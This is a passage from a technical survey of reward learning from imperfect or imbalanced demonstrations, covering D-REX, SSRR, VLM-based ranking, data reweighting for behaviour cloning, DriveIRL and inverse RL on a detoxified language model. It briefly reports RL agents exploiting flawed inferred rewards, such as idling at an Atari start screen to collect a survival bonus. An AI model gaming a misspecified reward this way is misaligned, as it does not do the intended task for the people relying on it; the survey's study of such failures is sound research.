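Ranking still takes human effort, and many existing datasets have no rankings. *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) introduces Disturbance-based Reward Extrapolation (D-REX), which generates ranked examples automatically. D-REX trains a policy to copy the demonstrations by behaviour cloning, then runs the clone, replacing each action with a random one with probability ε. It ranks runs with less noise above runs with more and passes the ranking to T-REX. The Atari experiments used five values of ε from 2% to 100%, with 20 runs at each.

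Having many comparisons helps narrow down the true reward. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, each correct comparison rules out all the weights on one side of a plane. When the planes are randomly placed, each comparison removes about half of the remaining wrong rewards, so ten remove about 99.9%. A wrong comparison would remove the true reward if treated as a strict constraint, but the logistic loss only penalises disagreement, so it can tolerate some errors.

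The automatic ranking is right if more noise really does mean worse performance. Let n be the number of actions, only one of which is best, and let c be the probability that the clone chooses it. With noise ε, the probability of a mistake at each step is

(1 − c)(1 − ε) + ε(n − 1)/n.

The first term covers steps where the clone acts and errs, and the second covers random actions that miss the best one. The sum rises with ε exactly when c is greater than 1/n, so the clone must choose the best action more often than chance. The novice who takes the highway on 30% of trips fails this test, because a driver choosing at random would take it on 50%. As noise increases from 0 to 100%, the clone's average return rises from 0.66 to 1.10, but D-REX ranks the runs in the opposite order and infers a preference for the frontage road.

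Brown and colleagues assume in their proof that c is the same in every state and that the states visited are independent. The proof is also about the number of mistakes, not how serious they are. A further result gives an upper bound on the return lost to accumulating mistakes. This bound grows with ε, but that does not prove that the loss itself grows. The experiments provide stronger evidence, since the clone's average return fell almost steadily as noise increased on two simulated robots and seven Atari games.

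### A ranking that puts the worst play first

Breakout shows how a clone that usually acts well can still break the assumption. The player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy bricks, and after missing the ball has to press a button to launch another. Brown and colleagues found that a clone with no noise may never press it, perhaps because the press is so rare in the recordings. Suppose there are five balls and four possible actions, and the clone plays the first ball well but never launches a second. With noise, a random press launches the next ball after 4/ε steps on average. The points per ball in this example are invented:

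| Noise | Average wait for a new ball | Balls played | Points per ball | Score | D-REX's rank | Correct rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | endless | 1 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 3 |
| 2% | 200 steps | 5 | 9 | 45 | 2 | 1 |
| 25% | 16 steps | 5 | 4 | 20 | 3 | 2 |
| 100% | 4 steps | 5 | 0.4 | 2 | 4 | 4 |

Two of the six comparisons between noise levels are wrong, and extra runs would repeat the same two errors. The damage to the reward is worse than that count suggests, because screens with no ball in play are most common in the runs that D-REX ranks highest and rarest in those it ranks lowest. The fitted reward may therefore favour these screens, and a policy trained on it would then be rewarded for never launching the ball.

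Brown and colleagues avoided zero noise for Atari, which corrects the ranking in this example. But the wait for a new ball is still longest at the lowest noise level, so the empty screen remains associated with a high rank. They found that the inferred reward often included a small bonus for staying alive, and that the agent sometimes stayed at the start screen collecting it. To counter this, they added four recordings of a player doing nothing and ranked them below everything else. They acknowledge that this puts some human knowledge of the task back into the ranking.

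### Long games and other shortcuts

D-REX beat the best demonstration on eight of the nine tasks, again counting the best of three runs. To check that the reward was more than a bonus for survival, Brown and colleagues trained another agent on a reward of +1 for every step:

| Game | Best demonstration | D-REX | +1 per step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beam Rider | 2,216 | 7,220 | 5,584 |
| Breakout | 59 | 95 | 69 |
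| Enduro | 134 | 248 | 0 |
| Pong | 14 | −9.5 | −5.3 |
| Qbert | 850 | 22,544 | 17,074 |
| Seaquest | 720 | 801 | 1 |
| Space Invaders | 930 | 1,123 | 624 |

D-REX did better in every game except Pong. But the constant reward also beat the best demonstration in three games without using any demonstrations, so outperforming the demonstrator does not prove that a method has inferred the right reward. Enduro and Seaquest provide more convincing evidence, because a player can prolong either game indefinitely by doing nothing.

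Length can mislead a ranking method because longer games often rank higher. Suppose the better of two games lasts 1,500 steps and the worse one 1,000. A constant reward of 0.01 per step gives them totals of 15 and 10, and the logistic model assigns the correct ranking a probability of 99.3%. Clips of equal length remove this direct effect, since a constant reward gives both the same total. However, features that become more common as a game goes on can still predict the label, and T-REX's rule that the better clip starts no earlier than the worse one makes them even more predictive.

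In Pong, T-REX's inferred reward came to favour long games with no clear winner. This is understandable because none of the demonstrations showed how to win, and better losing games last longer. A game ends when one side reaches 21 points, so the best demonstration, which lost by six, lasted 36 points, while a complete defeat lasts only 21.

*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls this kind of error reward confusion and describes a similar case from CoinRun, a game in which the coin is always on the right. An agent can learn that the goal is to run right rather than to get the coin. Held-out comparisons may not reveal the error because they contain the same correlation. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) found on three benchmark tasks that rewards learned from large amounts of preference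 data could have high test accuracy and still produce poor policies.

### SSRR: fitting the effect of noise

D-REX uses the order of the noise levels but not their size. *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression* (Chen, Paleja and Gombolay, 2020) proves that with three runs, the loss is lowest when the middle run's return is halfway between the other two. Noise levels of 0%, 1% and 100% therefore lead to the same three returns as levels of 0%, 50% and 100%, although a run with 1% noise is probably almost as good as one with none. The theorem assumes that each run's return can vary freely, so the middle return may not be exactly halfway when a network has to score thousands of shared observations consistently.

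Chen and colleagues measured how performance falls as noise increases in five Atari games and five simulated robot tasks. A sigmoid (S-shaped) curve fitted the results with an average R² of 0.996, compared with 0.812 for the relationship D-REX assumes. The curve's position and steepness varied by task.

Their method, Self-Supervised Reward Regression (SSRR), estimates this curve without knowing the true reward. It first runs adversarial IRL on the demonstrations to obtain a rough reward and a policy. It then adds different amounts of noise to the policy, scores the runs with the rough reward, and fits a sigmoid to the scores. Finally, it trains a new reward network to minimise

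(total reward of the run − height of the curve at the run's noise level)²,

averaged over the runs. The sigmoid smooths out erratic scores from the rough reward. Because the rough reward is least reliable on behaviour unlike that of the current policy, Chen and colleagues also add noise to the policy during adversarial training, a variant they call Noisy-AIRL.

They generated runs in several ways and gave the same runs to D-REX and SSRR. The figures are correlations between the inferred and true rewards:

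| Robot | Runs from a clone: D-REX | Runs from a clone: SSRR | Runs from Noisy-AIRL: D-REX | Runs from Noisy-AIRL: SSRR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HalfCheetah | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| Hopper | −0.02 | −0.05 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Ant | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.97 |

Fitting the curve made almost no difference when the runs came from a clone. On Hopper, most of the improvement came from the better runs, which helped both methods. The combination of Noisy-AIRL and the fitted curve was essential only on Ant.

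Policies trained on SSRR's rewards earned 2,853, 3,298 and 3,944 on the three robots, compared with 1,619, 1,574 and 2,185 for D-REX. For both methods, however, Chen and colleagues trained the policy on whichever of five inferred rewards correlated most strongly with the true reward. An analyst who does not know the true reward could not make that choice.

With SSRR, a robot arm also learned to hit a topspin shot in table tennis from five weak demonstrations. The policy succeeded on 75% of its strokes, compared with 20% for adversarial IRL, and its successful strokes returned the ball 32% faster than the demonstrations did.

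SSRR would not fix the problem in the Breakout example, because a sigmoid can only rise or only fall, while the score there first rises with noise and then falls. The rough reward could also hide the problem, since it comes from the same imperfect demonstrations. In the later paper *Towards Sample-efficient Apprenticeship Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration*, Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2021) identify two weaknesses of added noise. The harm it does depends on whether it occurs at a critical moment, and random slips represent only some of the ways in which people perform badly. They tried more systematic ways of degrading behaviour and obtained rewards that correlated with the true reward at least as well as before. Pan and colleagues likewise warn that the steady decline D-REX assumes may not hold in more complex tasks.

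### Correct comparisons in the wrong proportions

A ranking method can fail even when every comparison is correct. Kim and colleagues, whose own method uses bounds on each demonstrator's shortfall, prove this for a single choice among three actions. One demonstrator always takes the best action. Two nearly always take the second-best action and occasionally the best, and a fourth always takes the worst. The data contain three comparisons, each ranking one of the first three demonstrators above the fourth. The rewards are again non-negative and sum to 1, and the fit uses T-REX's loss.

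Rewarding the middling action helps explain two of the comparisons, while rewarding the best action mainly helps explain one. If the two middling demonstrators take the best action 5% of the time, the fit assigns all the reward to the middling action. The truly optimal policy then receives zero reward under the inferred reward function, which is the largest error possible. Repeating the same comparisons does not change the error.

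These data include no comparisons between the best demonstrator and the middling ones. A complete ranking adds two such comparisons, which move the whole reward to the best action. But class imbalance can bring the error back. Suppose 20 demonstrators always take the worst action. A complete and correct ranking then has 40 comparisons between a middling and a bad demonstrator, 20 between the best and a bad one, and only two between the best and a middling one. The fit gives 0.80 to the middling action and 0.20 to the best. Reweighting the two rare comparisons so that each counts four times is enough to put the best action ahead.

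The failure depends on the limit on total reward. Without that limit, the fit could satisfy every comparison in the complete ranking by widening the reward gaps. T-REX's network has no such limit, but its training stops after a set number of steps, which also keeps the gaps finite. A milder form of the problem may therefore remain.

### AI models as annotators

Recent work hands the ranking to vision-language models (VLMs), which take both images and text as input. Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna rank images of a simulated robot arm by how close the task was to completion. The images came from the robot's own attempts, and the inferred reward and the policy improved together. For rankings of three to five images they used the Plackett–Luce model, which extends the pairwise formula by treating a ranking as a series of choices, first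 of the best image, then of the best among the rest, and so on. The table shows average success rates over five runs, with the range across the VLM-based methods:

| Task | VLM rankings or comparisons | Oracle baseline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Open a drawer | 74–92% | 86% |
| Close a door | 39–54% | 100% |
| Press a button | 7–45% | 88% |

The VLM's judgements were good enough for the drawer task but left a large gap on the other two. The tests were favourable, because Katkuri and colleagues chose tasks whose completion is easy to see, adjusted the camera for each one and made the robot transparent so it would not block the view. The VLMs they tried were sensitive to camera position and had trouble with grasping. A smaller open model, Qwen3-VL-8B, produced no successful policy in a preliminary test. The study measured policy success but did not compare the VLM's rankings with human ones, so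 it cannot show how much of the gap came from wrong labels.

Longer rankings did not reliably help. A ranking of five images contains ten pairwise comparisons, but their errors are not independent. If the model puts the worst image first, four of the ten are wrong. Splitting rankings of five into pairs gave a 7% success rate on the button task, compared with 26% for the Plackett–Luce model, although the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

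*R2S-Eval* (2026) uses a VLM to compare videos of different robot policies and treats human comparisons as the standard the VLM should match. Both videos in a pair show the same task from the same starting position, and every task contributes the same number of comparisons, so a policy cannot rank highly just because its videos show easier or more common tasks.

Balanced sampling cannot correct a VLM's own biases. *Beyond Pixels* (2026) points out that VLM scores are neither calibrated nor smooth from one robot state to the next, which makes them more useful for coarse judgements than as a reward at every step. Rankings avoid part of this problem because they need only the order, but the order can also be wrong. *TrustRoboReward* (2026) describes four test cases, two involving scores and two involving comparisons, in which all four rival models gave the wrong answer. For one outcome that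 deserved the lowest score of 1, they gave scores of 4, 5, 5 and 5. The cases were chosen to show the advantages of a new model, so they do not indicate how often such errors occur. They do show that different models can make the same mistake, which a majority vote among them would not remove.

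## Robot demonstrations with common and rare subtasks: resampling and reweighting

Confidence scores and rankings help when some demonstrations are better than others, but a dataset of only good demonstrations can still contain very few examples of some behaviours. Parekh, Nemlekar and Losey study this problem in *Towards Balanced Behavior Cloning from Imbalanced Datasets*. Their robots learn by behaviour cloning, which does not infer a reward, so the results apply to IRL only where the two methods share mathematics.

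### How the training loss divides

Behaviour cloning minimises the average of −ln π(a | s) over the recorded state-action pairs, where π is the robot's policy. Up to a constant, this equals the average KL divergence between the human's policy and the robot's. Parekh and colleagues sort the pairs into k behaviours that occur in separate sets of states, such as reaching left for a block on the left and reaching right for one on the right. If behaviour i supplies a share ρᵢ of the pairs, the chance of drawing a particular pair is ρᵢ times its chance within that behaviour. The average therefore splits into

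loss = ρ₁L₁ + ρ₂L₂ + … + ρₖLₖ,

where Lᵢ is the average divergence within behaviour i.

For a very simple policy, whose average action is θ times the state, the best θ is the same weighted average of the best values for each behaviour alone. The driver model that had to use one gap for clear roads and pedestrians is an example. A neural network can treat different states differently, so Parekh and colleagues derive only an upper limit on its loss for each behaviour, Lᵢ. No Lᵢ can be negative, so each is at most the total loss divided by ρᵢ, that behaviour's share of the data. If training stops at a total loss of 0.1, a behaviour with a third of the data can have a loss of up to 0.3, and one with a seventh of the data up to 0.7. The actual losses may be much lower, since a large network can often fit every behaviour.

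### What carries over to MaxEnt IRL

The log-likelihood in MaxEnt IRL is also a sum over demonstrations, as *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) writes out, so it divides in the same way. *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2015) compares each path only with others that have the same start and goal. Each behaviour i that belongs to a particular start and goal then has its own normalising sum Zᵢ:

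L(w) = Σ ρᵢ (w · f̄ᵢ − ln Zᵢ(w)).

If the loss is again a KL divergence, the upper limit on each behaviour's loss also holds. The averaging formula for θ does not hold, because MaxEnt IRL matches average feature counts, and the weights that do this are generally not the average of the weights that would suit each behaviour.

Behaviour cloning has to learn reaching left and reaching right as two separate movements, whereas inverse reinforcement learning can explain both with a single reward for bringing the gripper close to the block. Every demonstration then helps to estimate the same reward weight. An imbalance that harms a cloned policy may therefore do little harm to an inferred reward with suitable features, though Parekh and colleagues did not test this.

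Rebalancing is risky in IRL when the demonstrator is free to choose between the behaviours, because equal weights would erase a real preference, as with the two routes to the airport.

### Blocks, drawers and long tails

In the experiments by Parekh and colleagues, the demonstrator was an already trained policy and had no such choice. In one task, a simulated robot arm had to open a drawer if a light bulb was on and move a slider if it was off. In a second task, the arm picked up a block from the left, middle or right of a table.

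The balanced datasets had 15 demonstrations of each opening task and 21 of each block position. In the imbalanced datasets, the rare opening task had 10 demonstrations and the common one had 20. The rare block position had 9, and the others had 27 each. Parekh and colleagues repeated training ten times per dataset. Success on the rare behaviour fell significantly in all five comparisons, with t-statistics from −2.3 for the middle block position to −6.7 for the drawer.

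Because the total number of demonstrations stayed the same, the result could mean that the common behaviours dominated the training or that nine demonstrations were too few. In *Beyond the Majority*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide evidence that the amount of data matters by itself. They started with 38 to 47 demonstrations for each of ten simulated tasks, then removed most of them so that the most common task had 46 and the rarest had 5. Average success on the seven rarest tasks fell from 43% to 15%.

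Success on the most common task also fell, from 79% to 57%, although Zhu and colleagues kept all 46 of its demonstrations and its share of the data rose from 11% to 30%. The demonstrations they removed from other tasks had probably been helping, since two of those tasks also involved moving a black bowl to a plate.

### Equal weight for each behaviour

The simplest remedy gives each of the k behaviours a total weight of 1/k. With 9, 27 and 27 demonstrations, each demonstration of the rare behaviour counts three times as much as one of a common behaviour. Parekh and colleagues did this by repeating the rare demonstrations. The resulting policies did about as well as policies trained on balanced data, except when the block was on the right, when they did significantly worse. A switch often obstructs the arm there, so the robot needs varied examples of getting past it, which repeated demonstrations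 don't provide.

Zhu and colleagues found almost no benefit from resampling. They drew demonstrations from task j in proportion to nⱼ^q, where nⱼ is the number available and a smaller q samples rare tasks more often. The success rate was 26.5% with the original data, 25.1% with resampling at q = 0.75 and q = 0.5, and 27.1% at q = 0.25. Setting q to 0.25 raises the rarest task's share of the training examples from 3% to 8%, but those examples still come from the same five demonstrations.

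Most of the additional failures occurred while the arm was approaching an object. Zhu and colleagues therefore took approach movements from the common tasks and replaced the objects in them with those from the rare tasks. Success rose to 36.1% in simulation, and from 39.1% to 54.1% on a real arm. The new examples helped only when the instructions were also rewritten to name the approach as a separate step.

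Equal weights also ignore differences in difficulty. Parekh and colleagues describe a robot that must learn to drop a ball into a large bin and to throw one at a moving target. With equal weights, it may master the first task and remain poor at the second. The throw also requires much more precision, so even equal losses would not mean equal success.

### Weight from held-out loss

Held-out demonstrations can also guide the weights. *DataMIL* (Dass, Khaddaj and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much each training example, or group of examples, lowers the policy's loss on a small held-out set from the target task, then trains on the examples with the largest estimated reductions. One way to make these estimates is to train many policies on random subsets of the data and regress held-out loss on which examples each subset contained. A faster way is to differentiate through the training process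 to compute how a small change in each example's weight affects the held-out loss.

An example does not get weight just because the policy fits it badly; training on it must improve the policy's fit to other data. In a simulated pick-and-place task with a wall in the way, a policy trained on the selected data succeeded seven times as often as one trained on the full dataset.

Dass and colleagues acknowledge that held-out loss is often a noisy predictor of a robot's success. Their method also requires demonstrations of the target task, which effectively determine what the robot should be good at. If the held-out set has the same imbalance as the training data, it will favour the same common behaviours.

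### Weight from excess loss

Another option is to give more weight to whichever behaviour currently has the highest training loss, but some data have a high loss under any policy. *ProMix* (Sima, Xue and Guo, 2026) gives the example of a noisy data source on which no policy can get a loss below 0.90, and a learnable one on which the current policy has a loss of 0.60 and could reach 0.20. Because the noisy source has the higher loss, it would get the extra weight, where it achieves nothing.

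The same thing happens in IRL even if the inferred reward is correct. With the driver's true gaps of +2 on a clear road and −1 in front of a pedestrian, the average loss is 0.37 in the first situation and 0.58 in the second, because the driver is less predictable there. Weighting by loss would therefore keep favouring the pedestrian scenes even after the reward had been learned correctly.

Hejna, Bhateja and colleagues (2024), in *Re-Mix*, subtract the loss of a reference policy trained on the unweighted data. The objective is

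min over policies, max over weights α, of Σ αᵢ (Lᵢ − Lᵢʳᵉᶠ).

Training alternates between raising the weights of sources with large excess loss and improving the policy under the new weights. In the example from Sima and colleagues, the reference policy has a loss of 0.90 on the noisy source and 0.50 on the learnable one. The excess loss is 0 on the noisy source and 0.10 on the learnable one, so training raises the weight of the learnable source.

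On a mixture of 11 robot datasets, Re-Mix's weights outperformed uniform sampling by 38% on average and weights chosen by human experts by 32%. On another large dataset, which Hejna and colleagues divided by scene, Re-Mix's weights made no notable difference until the researchers discarded most of the data.

Sima and colleagues measured how much the reference policy contributes. They used seven groups of real-robot data, learned the weights with a small model and then trained a larger one:

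| Weights | Average success | Success on the worst group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uniform | 68.4% | 51.4% |
| Full method | 76.2% | 68.5% |
| Without the reference policy | 72.4% | 54.2% |
| Without the penalty on uneven weights | 73.8% | 48.7% |

Without the reference policy, the weights went to noisy groups, but the result was still better than uniform sampling. The penalty in the last row stops all the weight from going to a single group. At the strength Sima and colleagues used, two groups with excess losses of 0.10 and 0 would get weights of 73% and 27%, instead of 100% and 0% without the penalty.

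Excess loss is useful only if the reference policy is well trained. If the reference memorises the data, its loss is near zero everywhere and the rule goes back to favouring whatever is hardest to fit. Hejna and colleagues found that training the reference for 50,000 steps too long lowered success by more than 15% on average. If the reference has failed to learn a rare behaviour, its high loss makes that behaviour look like noise.

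In tests by Parekh and colleagues, Re-Mix improved the rare slider task but made the drawer task worse. When they replaced the rare behaviours with poor demonstrations, mixing one poor demonstration with every two good ones, success fell on all five behaviours, significantly on four. They attribute this to the reference policy learning the plentiful good demonstrations reliably. But that would lower the reference loss on the good demonstrations and so raise their weight, the opposite of what happened. In their block-picking data, the reference loss was lower on the poor demonstrations (0.52) than on the good ones (0.93), and the reference policy may have memorised the poor ones.

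### The meta-gradient method

Parekh and colleagues propose a different reference, the lowest loss the robot could reach on each behaviour if it made the best use of the whole dataset. To estimate it for behaviour i, they start with some weights α and update the policy by one gradient step on the weighted loss. They then differentiate through that step to find how a small change in α would have altered the updated policy's loss on behaviour i, and adjust α to lower that loss. Demonstrations of other behaviours can keep some weight if they help. The final loss on behaviour i becomes its reference in the same min-max procedure.

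The table shows how much weight each rule gave to the poor demonstrations:

| Rule | Block picking | Drawer and slider |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original shares | 33% | 33% |
| Highest loss, no reference | 50% | 52% |
| Excess loss (Re-Mix) | 53% | 50% |
| Meta-gradient reference | 6% | 6% |

In block picking, the meta-gradient method was significantly better at all three positions than using no reference, and better at two than Re-Mix. The differences in the drawer and slider task were not significant. On imbalanced data without poor demonstrations, all three rules tended to improve on the original shares, but only the meta-gradient method did so significantly for every behaviour.

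The explanation is less certain than the result. In block picking, the estimated lowest possible losses were 1.89 for the poor demonstrations and 1.51 for the good ones, but Re-Mix's reference policy had already reached 0.52 and 0.93. Unless the two methods measured loss on different scales, the estimates are not the lowest possible losses.

The method also requires information about which demonstrations belong together, and its objective does not identify the better group. Poor demonstrations lose weight when they are hard to fit, so consistent mistakes might not be down-weighted, as can happen with VILD. Parekh and colleagues acknowledge that, more broadly, accurate imitation does not guarantee success at the task. Manually chosen weights still did better than the learned ones.

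### Rare or wrong?

Methods for label noise usually favour examples the model fits well, since it tends to fit mislabelled examples badly. Methods for class imbalance favour examples the model fits badly, since these tend to come from rare classes. Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2018) point out in *Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning* that the two ideas contradict each other when a dataset is both noisy and imbalanced.

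Suppose a partly trained model of the driver predicts an 85% chance of keeping speed and a 15% chance of braking in every situation. The record contains one real instance of braking, for a pedestrian, and one false instance that a faulty logger added on a clear road. Both braking entries have a loss of −ln 0.15, or 1.90, compared with 0.16 for keeping speed. A noise filter would discard both, and an imbalance method would give both more weight.

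Ren and colleagues argue that the problem has no well-defined solution without some unbiased data to establish what is right. Their method uses a small, clean and balanced validation set. At every training step, it checks whether updating the model on each training example would lower the loss on this set. Examples that would lower it are weighted in proportion to how much they help, and the rest get zero weight.

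If the driver model has a separate gap for each situation, this check gives weight to the real braking record and none to the false record. In the clean data, the driver keeps speed only 27% of the time in front of pedestrians, so these data lower the pedestrian gap, as the real record does. On clear roads, the driver keeps speed 88% of the time, so the clean data raise the clear-road gap, while the false record lowers it.

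Drivers sometimes brake on clear roads, and those records also get no weight until the prediction passes 88%. Ren and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, training converges to a stationary point of the clean-set loss, so the fit should end up near the frequencies in the clean set. For IRL, the clean set must include the demonstrator's ordinary slips at their natural rate, or the inferred gap will be too large.

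The tests used image classifiers. In one, the training data contained up to 200 images of the digit 9 for every 4. With only ten balanced validation images, the error rate rose by about 2 percentage points at the most extreme ratio, far less than with resampling or inverse-frequency weights. Other tests mislabelled 40% of the images in CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes. The figures are accuracies in per cent, and the two columns use different networks:

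| Method | Wrong labels spread over all classes | Wrong labels all in one class |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No correction | 68.0 | 59.5 |
| Random weights | 86.1 | 69.5 |
| No correction, then further training on clean images | 78.7 | 82.8 |
| Weights learned from clean images | 86.9 | 86.7 |

When the label errors were spread evenly, random weights worked almost as well as learned ones, perhaps because they keep the network from memorising wrong labels. When all the errors favoured one class, which also made the data imbalanced, a clean set of only ten images per class made a large difference. The method roughly triples the training time.

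### Rare manoeuvres in driving data

Direct evidence about rare behaviours in IRL is scarce. The closest case is DriveIRL, a driving system trained on 182,032 eleven-second scenes from Las Vegas. *Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues, 2022) describes the system and reports that the car was driving straight in 89.6% of the scenes. For each scene, DriveIRL generates usually 50 to 150 possible trajectories, and a neural network gives each a reward. Training maximises the MaxEnt likelihood of the generated trajectory closest to the human driver's.

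To counter the imbalance, Phan-Minh and colleagues used focal loss, which multiplies each scene's loss by (1 − P)², where P is the probability the model gives the demonstrated trajectory. A scene with P = 0.9 keeps 1% of its loss, and one with P = 0.1 keeps 81%. In 1,000 simulated scenes, focal loss lowered the collision rate from 0.4% to 0.1% and raised the safety score from 0.910 to 0.925. It also worked better than training on a more balanced dataset.

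The difference in collisions amounts to about three scenes, so it could be chance. The scores are averages over all scenes, so they do not show whether rare manoeuvres improved. Phan-Minh and colleagues had also removed lane changes from the data because they mainly wanted the car to learn to follow traffic. They could not measure the error in the inferred reward because the real driver's reward is unknown.

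Focal loss also distorts the reward. For the person who chooses A 90% of the time, the loss is lowest at a predicted share of 69%, which gives a reward gap of 0.82 instead of the true 2.20. As with symmetric label noise, the learned reward still ranks the two options correctly. That may be enough for a system that only picks the best trajectory in each scene, but not for a planner that adds up rewards over many steps.

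Most other work on imbalance in driving data trains policies. *RedLight-VLA* (2026), for example, addresses imbalance in the demonstrations used to train a driving policy. It argues that existing reweighting methods need class labels, depend on the changing state of the training process or add parameters to learn. *Mining the Long Tail* (2025) scores each moment by how rare the driver's action is, so emergency braking and sharp turns count for more than driving straight. It uses these scores in offline reinforcement learning, which trains a policy from recorded data.

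These weights would bias an inferred reward even with perfect data and a correct model. In the driving example with 95% clear roads, the driver keeps speed 85% of the time overall and brakes 15% of the time. Weighting each action by the inverse of its frequency subtracts ln(0.85 / 0.15), or about 1.74, from every gap. The clear-road gap falls from 2 to 0.26 and the pedestrian gap from −1 to −2.74, so the inferred driver is almost indifferent between braking and keeping speed on an empty road. Weighting by the inverse frequency of the situation would leave both gaps unchanged.

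## Toxic and non-toxic text: changing the class ratio when recovering a language model's reward

Researchers can train a language model, unlike a human driver, on a reward they choose, then test whether IRL recovers that reward from the model's text. *Insights from the Inverse* (Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues, 2024) tests this with toxicity, meaning rude or abusive language, and varies how much of the data is toxic.

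### From detoxified text to a reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on a reward that stands in for human judgement. The set-up here is much the same as in *The Alignment Auditor*. A toxicity classifier provides the true reward. For each prompt, the detoxified model's continuation is the demonstration, and the continuation the model gave before RLHF is the worse alternative.

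The inferred reward of a text o is again a weighted sum, now with a constant b:

R(o) = w · h(o) + b,

where h(o) is the original model's internal representation of the text. If x is the demonstration's reward minus the alternative's, the loss for the pair is −x when x is positive and −2x when x is negative. Putting a pair in the wrong order therefore costs twice as much as putting it in the right order gains. Subtracting one reward from the other cancels b, so the pairs contain no information about it. That becomes a problem when the reward has to classify single texts.

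### A test with 500 short sentences

The small test used 500 sentences, 250 toxic and 250 non-toxic, that each describe someone or something with one adjective. Joselowitz and colleagues first trained Pythia-70M, an open model with 70 million parameters, to write both kinds. Its 500 outputs contained 151 toxic adjectives, 217 non-toxic ones and 132 that were on neither the toxic nor the non-toxic list, mostly invented words. After RLHF, 499 of 500 outputs were non-toxic and none were toxic.

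The inferred reward had a precision of 0.75, a recall of 0.90 and a Kendall's tau of 0.40. The unrounded precision, 0.745033, matches 225/302, and the recall matches 225/250, so the reward correctly classified 225 of the 250 sentences in one class and 173 of the 250 in the other, an accuracy of 79.6%. Joselowitz and colleagues describe it as strong on toxic outputs in one place and on non-toxic outputs in another, so it is unclear which class it classified better. The tau is better than it looks, because the highest possible tau-b for two equal classes is 0.71.

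### Toxic examples helped and non-toxic ones hurt

In the first ratio experiment, Joselowitz and colleagues kept all the non-toxic examples and gradually added toxic ones. Precision rose from 0.64 with no toxic examples to a peak of 0.74, tau rose steadily, and recall stayed high. In the second, they kept all the toxic examples and gradually added non-toxic ones. Recall again stayed high, but precision and tau fell.

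In both experiments, the reward was better when the toxic share was higher. Class balance does not explain both results. The reward improved in the first experiment as the data became more balanced, but it got worse when non-toxic examples were added to an all-toxic set, which also made the data more balanced.

Precision depends on the class shares in the test set, so a changing test set could have produced the same pattern. That seems unlikely, because a precision of 0.64 with no toxic training examples is only possible if the test set contained both classes, so it did not simply copy the training mix. If the test set was balanced and recall stayed at 0.90, the rise in precision from 0.64 to 0.74 means the false-alarm rate fell from 51% to 32%.

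Joselowitz and colleagues conclude from the 0.64 that a reward model can learn what is good from non-toxic examples alone. But a margin method has to compare the demonstrations with other text, and their algorithm starts with text from a random policy, which may have provided some of the contrast.

The paper offers two explanations for the decline in the second experiment. The toxic examples may already supply most of the useful contrast, and further non-toxic ones may be redundant or have ambiguous labels. The detoxified model's output was repetitive, with only 31 different adjectives among its 499 non-toxic ones, but redundant data should make the results level off, not get worse. Ambiguous labels could make them worse, but word lists determined the labels in this test, so there was no disagreement between annotators. A shift in the classification threshold could lower precision, but it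 cannot fully explain the decline because tau depends only on the order of the rewards.

Repetition could still do harm because the reward is linear. If the reward cannot fit every example, the 31 common adjectives pull w towards whatever they share, which may be something other than a lack of toxicity. One could check this by adding non-toxic sentences with new adjectives. If tau then stopped falling, repetition was probably the cause.

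Another possible explanation is that toxic data improve the representation h(o), but adding toxic pairs cannot do this if h(o) stays fixed while the reward is fitted. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) reports an improvement that arises in pretraining. In Olmo-1B models pretrained on different mixtures of clean and toxic text, the linear representation of toxicity became less entangled with other features as the toxic share grew, which should help a linear reward.

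*Learning from Failures* (Patel, Bou and colleagues, 2025) tested the ratio more cleanly by keeping the total number of pairs fixed and varying the share that contained one toxic and one non-toxic text. In most of the other pairs, both texts were non-toxic. The inferred reward came closer to the true one as the share of toxic–non-toxic pairs rose.

Imbalance of this kind also creates label noise. The detoxified model's text is always labeled as better, even when both texts are non-toxic and the label has little to do with toxicity. If 40% of the pairs contrast toxic with non-toxic text and the labels on the other 60% are correct only half the time, 30% of all pairs are in the wrong order. Any systematic difference in style between the two models makes this worse, because the learned reward can then reflect style instead of toxicity.

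### Larger models and a misplaced threshold

The main experiments used Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, with 750 toxic and 750 non-toxic comments for training and 250 of each for testing. The comments came from Jigsaw, a Google unit that publishes toxicity data. Joselowitz and colleagues wanted perfect demonstrations and seem to have used the non-toxic comments for this. If so, the experiment tests whether a reward fitted to human-labelled text can predict other human labels, which is easier than recovering a reward from a model's own outputs. They also report that both inferred rewards were more accurate than the original classifier, whereas a perfectly recovered reward would only have matched its accuracy.

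The reported accuracies are 84.15% and 88.52%, but the appendix gives a different picture. Sensitivity here is the recall for toxic comments, and specificity is the share of non-toxic comments that it classifies as non-toxic. With equal classes, accuracy is the average of the two:

| | 70M | 410M |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Specificity | 99.2% | 74.0% |
| Sensitivity | 50.0% | 95.2% |
| Accuracy these imply | 74.6% | 84.6% |
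| Accuracy in the main text | 84.15% | 88.52% |

The abstract's figure of up to 85% fits the appendix better than the main text. A single run on 500 comments can only give an accuracy that is a multiple of 0.2%, so the main text's figures may be averages over several runs.

The choice of threshold could also explain much of the gap. The 70M reward gave non-toxic comments an average of 11.06 and toxic ones an average of 1.07, with standard deviations of 5.78 and 4.89. The means are nearly two standard deviations apart, but a threshold of zero classifies about half of the toxic comments as non-toxic. If the scores are roughly normal, a threshold near 6 would give an accuracy of about 83%. The pairwise loss doesn't set the best threshold at zero, because b cancels. Patel and colleagues avoid this problem by choosing the threshold on the training data.

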